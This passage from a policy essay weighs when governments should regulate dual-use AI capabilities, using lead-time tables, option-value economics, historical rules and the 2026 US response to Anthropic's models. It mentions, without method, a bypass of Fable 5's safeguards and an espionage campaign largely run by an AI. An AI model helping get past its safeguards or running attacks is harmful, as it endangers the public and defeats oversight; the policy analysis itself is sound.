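| Vaccine against a new flu strain | About 6 months to the first doses | No | Only the first doses |
| Vaccine against a new kind of virus | 11 months to authorisation | No | No |

Software defenders can finish some of their most useful work in time, but most biological defences would be late. To have a screening rule ready when the capability spreads, a government that needs 12 months to make the rule would have to start five to eight months before any model has the capability. If it needs 30 months, it would have to start about two years before, when it would have only a forecast to act on.

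The table makes vaccines look like a faster defense than they are. A company can patch a flaw before anyone attacks, because the flaw is already in its code and a model can find it. Nobody can finish a vaccine against an engineered virus until they know what the virus is, and the attacker won't reveal that in advance. The eleven months therefore start at the outbreak, however long the buffer was. People can shorten them by building factories, setting up trial networks and developing treatments that work against whole families of viruses beforehand.

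Every month saved matters a lot because infections multiply. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every two weeks, it reaches about 14,000 cases after 100 days and about 740,000 after 180. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home and recover, so these figures exaggerate the later growth. Masks and early detection still matter even if a vaccine is on its way, because lengthening the doubling time from two weeks to four would cut cases at 180 days to under 9,000 in this example.

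Malicious software can also spread quickly, and some victims of a cyberattack can't recover in time. But an operator can often disconnect a machine, restore a backup and install a patch within days, and one patch works for every copy of the same program.

Governments may also have more time to respond to biological threats than the table shows. Someone who downloads a model that can plan an attack on a computer network can try the attack the same day, but someone with a plan for making a virus still has to carry it out in a laboratory, where most novices fail. If that takes an attacker a year, a screening rule that takes 12 months to introduce could be in force before the virus exists. But a trained biologist might need much less time, so a government that counted on the delay would be assuming that attackers lack skill.

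Filters can protect both fields in the meantime. A hosted model can refuse questions about pathogens as easily as questions about exploits, and Fable 5 refused both. But filters give incomplete protection once an equally capable open-weight model appears, which is about when the slower safeguards, such as screening and stockpiles, are needed. Agencies will waste most of a successful filter's value if they treat it as a solution instead of using the extra months to work on those safeguards.

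### Ball's third condition

The American government issued an order eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos and restricted its successors within ten weeks, far sooner than Ball's window of 6 to 18 months. The response looks slower when measured from earlier warnings. In November 2025, about seven months before the order, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign run largely by its AI, and British officials had forecast more frequent and effective attacks six months before that report. Ball was right that the government would respond, though Congress had passed no new law on frontier models.

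The competence of the government's response is more doubtful. The June order gave sensible tasks to suitable agencies and put the defence of hospitals and small banks ahead of any restriction on developers. But the process behind it was poor, because one telephone call could stop an order officials had already prepared. The action against Fable 5 was worse prepared. The Commerce Department had to stretch an export law, gave Anthropic no written explanation of the danger and cut off many thousands of users who were not its target. When it reversed itself, it published no standard from which the next developer could learn what to expect.

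Anthropic reports that the US government, the British government's testing institute and private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping to examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. US officials could have objected then, but they objected three days after the release, based on one company's report. This suggests that the government had testers but no agreed rule for deciding which test result should stop a release. Anthropic says the industry also lacks a shared way of judging how serious a bypass is, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic lost sales, so its account deserves some caution, but the government has not published a different one.

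Early preparation helped somewhat. Anthropic and federal agencies had been testing models together for nearly two years, and researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could examine both the old and the new safeguards during the dispute. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were extremely strong. Without those researchers, Commerce would have had to rely on the company's claims or keep the model off the market for longer. California's SB 53 was also already in force, because the state had begun work on the law two years before Mythos.

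The government had also discarded some earlier preparation. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave agencies several tasks similar to those in Executive Order 14409, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025 and ordered comparable work 16 months later, after Mythos. The agencies might have produced a clear testing standard in that time, or nothing useful, but they can't get those months back, and 16 months is longer than most of the lead times in the table.

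Officials also improvised under unusually good conditions. Anthropic announced the capability itself and kept Mythos Preview on its own servers, with a limited group of users, while the government worked out what to do. If a developer had published the weights of an equally capable model on 7 April, people could have downloaded copies for eight weeks before Trump signed the order. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want federal testers to develop methods for open-weight models now, including tests that assume users will remove the safeguards.

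## What acting early costs, and what acting late costs

Option value can favour either waiting or acting, depending on which mistake would be harder to reverse. Postponing a rule leaves a government free to decide later that it never needed one. Holding back a dangerous model also keeps a choice open, because the government can still release the model later but could not undo a pandemic that the model helped someone start.

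Economists first worked this out for land, when Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area permanently before anyone knows what it would be worth if preserved. They called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

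Suppose that damming a valley would bring $10 million of benefits in the first ten years. After that, it is equally likely to bring another $60 million or to lose $50 million, because the valley may contain a valuable species. On average, building now is worth $15 million and building in ten years is worth $5 million, so a planner who looks only at the averages will build now. But if the planner will learn in ten years which outcome to expect, she can wait and build only if the dam would bring the $60 million. Waiting is then worth $30 million (0.5 × 60), twice as much as building now. The quasi-option value is the $25 million that the information adds to the value of waiting.

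Irreversibility does not always justify waiting. If the first ten years brought $40 million, building now would be worth $45 million and be the right choice. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defends the original argument, pointing out that it only corrected a bias towards taking irreversible actions too soon and never ruled them out.

Regulation is more complicated than the dam because both the harm and the cost of preventing it may be permanent. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of pollution. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait, but waiting could permanently damage an ecosystem.

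In his numerical example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of damage on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it now. But waiting is better by $87 million, because the government will learn in ten years whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year. If the pollution disperses at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million.

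Greater uncertainty can also strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck widened the possible damage to either $0 or $40 a ton, keeping the average the same, waiting became better by $506 million, because a government that waits can skip the policy if the damage turns out to be zero. But this assumes that a policy adopted ten years late can still prevent most of the harm. If the bad outcome is an outbreak in year three, the government loses far more by waiting.

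### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Waiting is worth little if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Two economic models of AI lead to very different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology is. People learn about the danger simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

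Under these assumptions, industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting where misuse would do the least harm. In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce. Full adoption takes about 40 years because people learn slowly whether a disaster is coming. After 20 years without one, the chance that one is coming has fallen only to about 8%.

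If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because a faster-improving technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Its distant benefits are also so large that a short delay matters less. Private companies would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or creating a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk industries may adopt it freely while high-risk ones must wait until a set date.

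The effect of faster improvement reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that people might learn by trying the technology in a few industries first. Their model assumes a planner who decides for everyone, which is a more serious limitation for dual-use capabilities. A tax can delay adoption by a hospital but not by a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, so slow adoption could leave defenders without tools that attackers already have.

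*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), which came before Gans's work on staged access, assumes that nobody discovers a harm unless people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans calls this learning by doing, in contrast to the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

Suppose using an AI system everywhere brings $100 million a year and, if the system is harmful, does $300 million of damage. The government thinks there is a 35% chance that it is harmful. The expected damage is $105 million, so a government that could not learn more would keep the system off the market. But if everyone uses it for a year, the government learns whether it is harmful. The expected loss that year is $5 million, and there is a 65% chance that the system is safe and brings $100 million the next year, so the expected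 gain over the two years is $60 million. The government should release the system even though it expects a loss in the first year.

This depends on being able to withdraw the system. If nobody can stop using it after the first year, full release loses $10 million over the two years. Releasing it for a little under half of its uses gains about $10 million, because a partial release has a fair chance of revealing the harm and leaves fewer users stuck. Gans compares the first-period adoption that is best in each case with what would be best if nobody could learn:

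| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence. The result for pessimists does not extend to someone who is almost certain of harm, because that person will not try the technology at all.

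Fisher and Hanemann dealt with the same disagreement in environmental economics. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a field contains oil, but a biologist can study a plant's medicinal value without clearing the forest. They thought the second kind of learning was often more relevant to conservation, though which kind applies is an empirical question. How much use is needed also matters, because a small trial may reveal nearly as much as a full release. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise recommends small experiments over a pause.

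People can learn about cyber capabilities from both testing and harmful use. Testers can watch a model attack a simulated network, but it took real attacks to show that criminals in autumn 2026 would rely mostly on cheap models and old flaws. With engineered pathogens, learning from harmful use would mean learning from an outbreak, so Gans's argument for quick release fails for that danger. The argument for delay is also weak unless somebody uses the time to run informative laboratory trials.

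### How much an early rule can cost

A hypothetical case combines the costs of acting early and acting late. A rule costs C and prevents a loss L if a government adopts it now. The danger is real with probability p. If the government waits, it will adopt the rule only if the danger proves real, but the loss will then have a probability q of occurring before the rule starts working.

Acting now costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If there is one, the government has to pay for the rule anyway and may suffer the loss as well, so the expected cost of waiting is p(C + qL). Acting now is cheaper when C is less than this, which means:

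C/L < pq/(1 − p)

If p is 10% and q is 30%, the limit is 3.3%. The government could justify a rule costing up to $3.3 billion to prevent a loss of $100 billion. If it cannot repeal a needless rule, and the rule therefore costs three times as much, the limit falls to 1.1%, or $1.1 billion.

People who disagree about the danger will get very different limits. With q still at 30% and a rule that the government can repeal, someone who thinks the danger has a 1% chance of being real gets a limit of 0.3%, and someone who thinks the chance is 20% gets 7.5%.

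The value of q depends on how long the public is exposed. The period of exposure is the rule's lead time, minus any months of warning before a model has the capability, minus the months the capability then takes to spread. The next table assumes that a real danger has a 5% chance of striking in each exposed month, and keeps p at 10%.

| Case | Lead time (months) | Warning | Spread | Months exposed | q | Limit on C/L |
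|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick safeguard | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fast law | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 26% | 2.9% |
| Fast law, model open-weight from the start | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 46% | 5.1% |
| Slow law | 24 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 60% | 6.7% |
| Slow law, a year's warning | 24 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 26% | 2.9% |

The government has no reason to impose the quick safeguard early, because the safeguard will be ready before the capability spreads. The slow law can justify more than twice the cost of the fast one, but a year's warning removes that difference if the government acts during that year.

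The calculation assumes that an early rule works. If the rule has only an even chance of covering the real danger, the limit falls by about half. The calculation also assumes that evidence will eventually show whether the danger is real, which biological tests have so far failed to do. Finally, it counts only the rule's financial cost. When a government restricts a dual-use model, it also prevents defenders from using the model to stop attacks, some of which could be serious.

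### Early rules that went wrong

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was an early rule that covered the wrong devices. Record companies feared that digital recorders would let people make endless perfect copies, so Congress required the recorders to block copies of copies and put a royalty on the machines and their blank tapes. The law did not cover general-purpose computers, which soon became the main way to copy music. Record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, but lost because a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the law did not cover the device.

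Winter and Bullock contrast this law with the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which they think looks better in hindsight. The Act was a mistake, but mostly a minor one. It slightly raised the price of products that few people bought, and it left the record companies unprotected. A rule like this is a good reason not to trust forecasts, but it doesn't show that early rules do great damage.

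Winter and Bullock write that excessive regulation of nuclear power arguably deprived people of cheap, clean electricity, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if nuclear plants had been cheaper to build. If they are right, rules meant to prevent a rare disaster caused a larger harm, which hardly anyone noticed because deaths from coal smoke are spread over many places and years.

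It is hard to say how much of this was due to regulation. American utilities also cancelled reactors because interest rates were high and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. South Korea regulated its reactors too, and built them much more cheaply. Nuclear power is also a doubtful case of acting too early, because regulators added many of the expensive requirements after reactors were running, some in response to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The case is better evidence that safety rules are easier to add than to remove.

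The most recent example is the European Union's AI Act, which places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most of these uses and a year later for AI built into products that already had safety rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

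When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Several countries had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the law. The Commission was under political pressure as well. Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness had urged the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap with the United States and China, and digital-rights groups saw the delay as a concession to industry.

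The postponement can support either side. Advocates of waiting can say that legislators set duties before anyone knew how to meet them. Advocates of acting early can reply that standards take years to write, and that nobody would have begun without a law. Both can accept that the EU scheduled the duties before it had the means to enforce them. The delay hurt companies that had prepared on time more than those that had done nothing, so next time a company may reasonably wait to see whether the deadline will hold.

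The high-risk duties mostly concern how people use AI, so this history is less informative about dual-use capabilities in frontier models. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models were already in force.

### Late rules and the restrictions of June 2026

Winter and Bullock argue that a government without expertise may adopt "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation" once it realises how much is at stake. Nuclear power again provides an example. In late 2010 the German government extended the lives of its reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and by that summer parliament had voted to close them all by 2022. The accident, which followed an earthquake and tsunami in Japan, had not changed the condition of Germany's reactors. Coal plants then supplied part of the missing power. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for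 decades, so panic doesn't fully explain the reversal.

The invented calculation assumes that a hurried rule costs the same as an early one. If the hurried rule costs three times as much, the limit on an early rule rises from 3.3% to 4.3%. An early rule that nobody can repeal changes the limit much more, because at p = 10% the danger is nine times as likely to be imaginary as real. At p = 50%, the two effects cancel out exactly. People who think a danger is remote should therefore worry more about rules that last too long than about hurried ones, and people who think it probable should do the reverse.

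The main AI example of hurried action is the Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which followed a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The best defence of the restrictions is that they were temporary, whereas an attack might have done permanent harm. If the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone with an account could have used those abilities, and officials may not have known how much it unlocked. Anthropic was able to restore access within a day once the government agreed. It also added a stronger filter, although the filter's extra false alarms are a lasting drawback.

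But the known evidence was thin for such a broad measure. Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack, and any business could already find flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. The department has published nothing showing that the bypass went further. The measure also deprived defenders of the same tool.

Based on public evidence, the bypass justified an urgent repair and perhaps a short suspension of the affected functions, but not withdrawing the whole model from every user. Secret evidence of a worse breach could change that judgement.

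Some rules made after a disaster have worked well. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 Americans. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and it became the foundation of American drug regulation. Legislators could build on a bill to reform the drug laws that Congress had been considering since 1933. The Commerce Department had no comparable plan in June 2026, and its lack of preparation may explain more about the result than when it acted.

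### Making early rules easy to undo

In the invented case, easy repeal tripled what a government could justify spending on an early rule. Pindyck's pollution example gives a similar result. Waiting was slightly better because the government could never recover the $2 billion. If it could cancel the policy after ten years and recover at least about three quarters of the money, acting now would be better. He adds that companies expecting a reversal would put off some of their spending. This delay makes a mistaken policy cheaper, but with a safety rule, the protection might not be ready when people need it.

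**Expiry dates** make repeal the default. The Patriot Act set 16 surveillance provisions to lapse at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two, including the one the government used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, were renewed several times before lapsing in 2020. Congress had to debate the powers again because of the expiry dates, but most of the powers outlasted the emergency that led to them.

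An expiry date can also end a rule that people still need. From 2007 the US government inspected the security of chemical plants whose materials terrorists might steal or use in an attack. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the programme, and the inspectors lost their authority, although nobody had shown that the danger had passed. In the invented case, even if a needed rule lapsed one time in five, the limit would be about 2.7%, still more than twice the limit for a rule that nobody can repeal. The advantage would shrink if legislators let useful rules lapse more often.

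**Review clauses** avoid accidental lapses because the rule stays in force until somebody changes it, but a review may change nothing. Reviews can also be too infrequent. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, about five doublings will occur between reviews held every two years. A legislature could instead require a review whenever testers report a large jump in capability.

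**Delegated definitions** let an agency correct a threshold without a new statute. California could not have corrected SB 1047's cost test this way. Delegated definitions help less when the mistake is in the law's structure. Officials can amend the EU AI Act's computing threshold, but the statute fixes the Act's focus on models rather than the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock report that this focus has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one. Changing the computing threshold would not resolve that confusion.

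In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a theoretical case for rules that change over time. Their model includes learning from use and learning from the passage of time. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, cannot scale it back, and may care too little about the harm to others. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. They find that an adaptive speed limit protects best against the worst case. This limit caps how far the company may expand in each period, and the regulator resets it as evidence arrives.

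For example, a regulator might let a developer offer a model to 1,000 organisations in the first month and 10,000 in the second if no serious misuse appears. A developer with private evidence of danger may choose to expand more slowly than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in their model, this freedom never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had controlled the pace directly. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later, which matters because developers will ignore a limit they expect officials to drop. The same approach works if the delay gives people time to make the technology safer.

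These results apply only if a regulator can measure how widely a model is used and enforce the cap, which is plausible when the model runs on its developer's servers. An open-weight model goes from no outside users to an unlimited number in one step, and no later cap can slow the spread. The nearest equivalent to a cap is a short hold before release. Unless tests find a danger, the hold ends automatically, and the developer can publish the weights without waiting for a legislature to repeal it.
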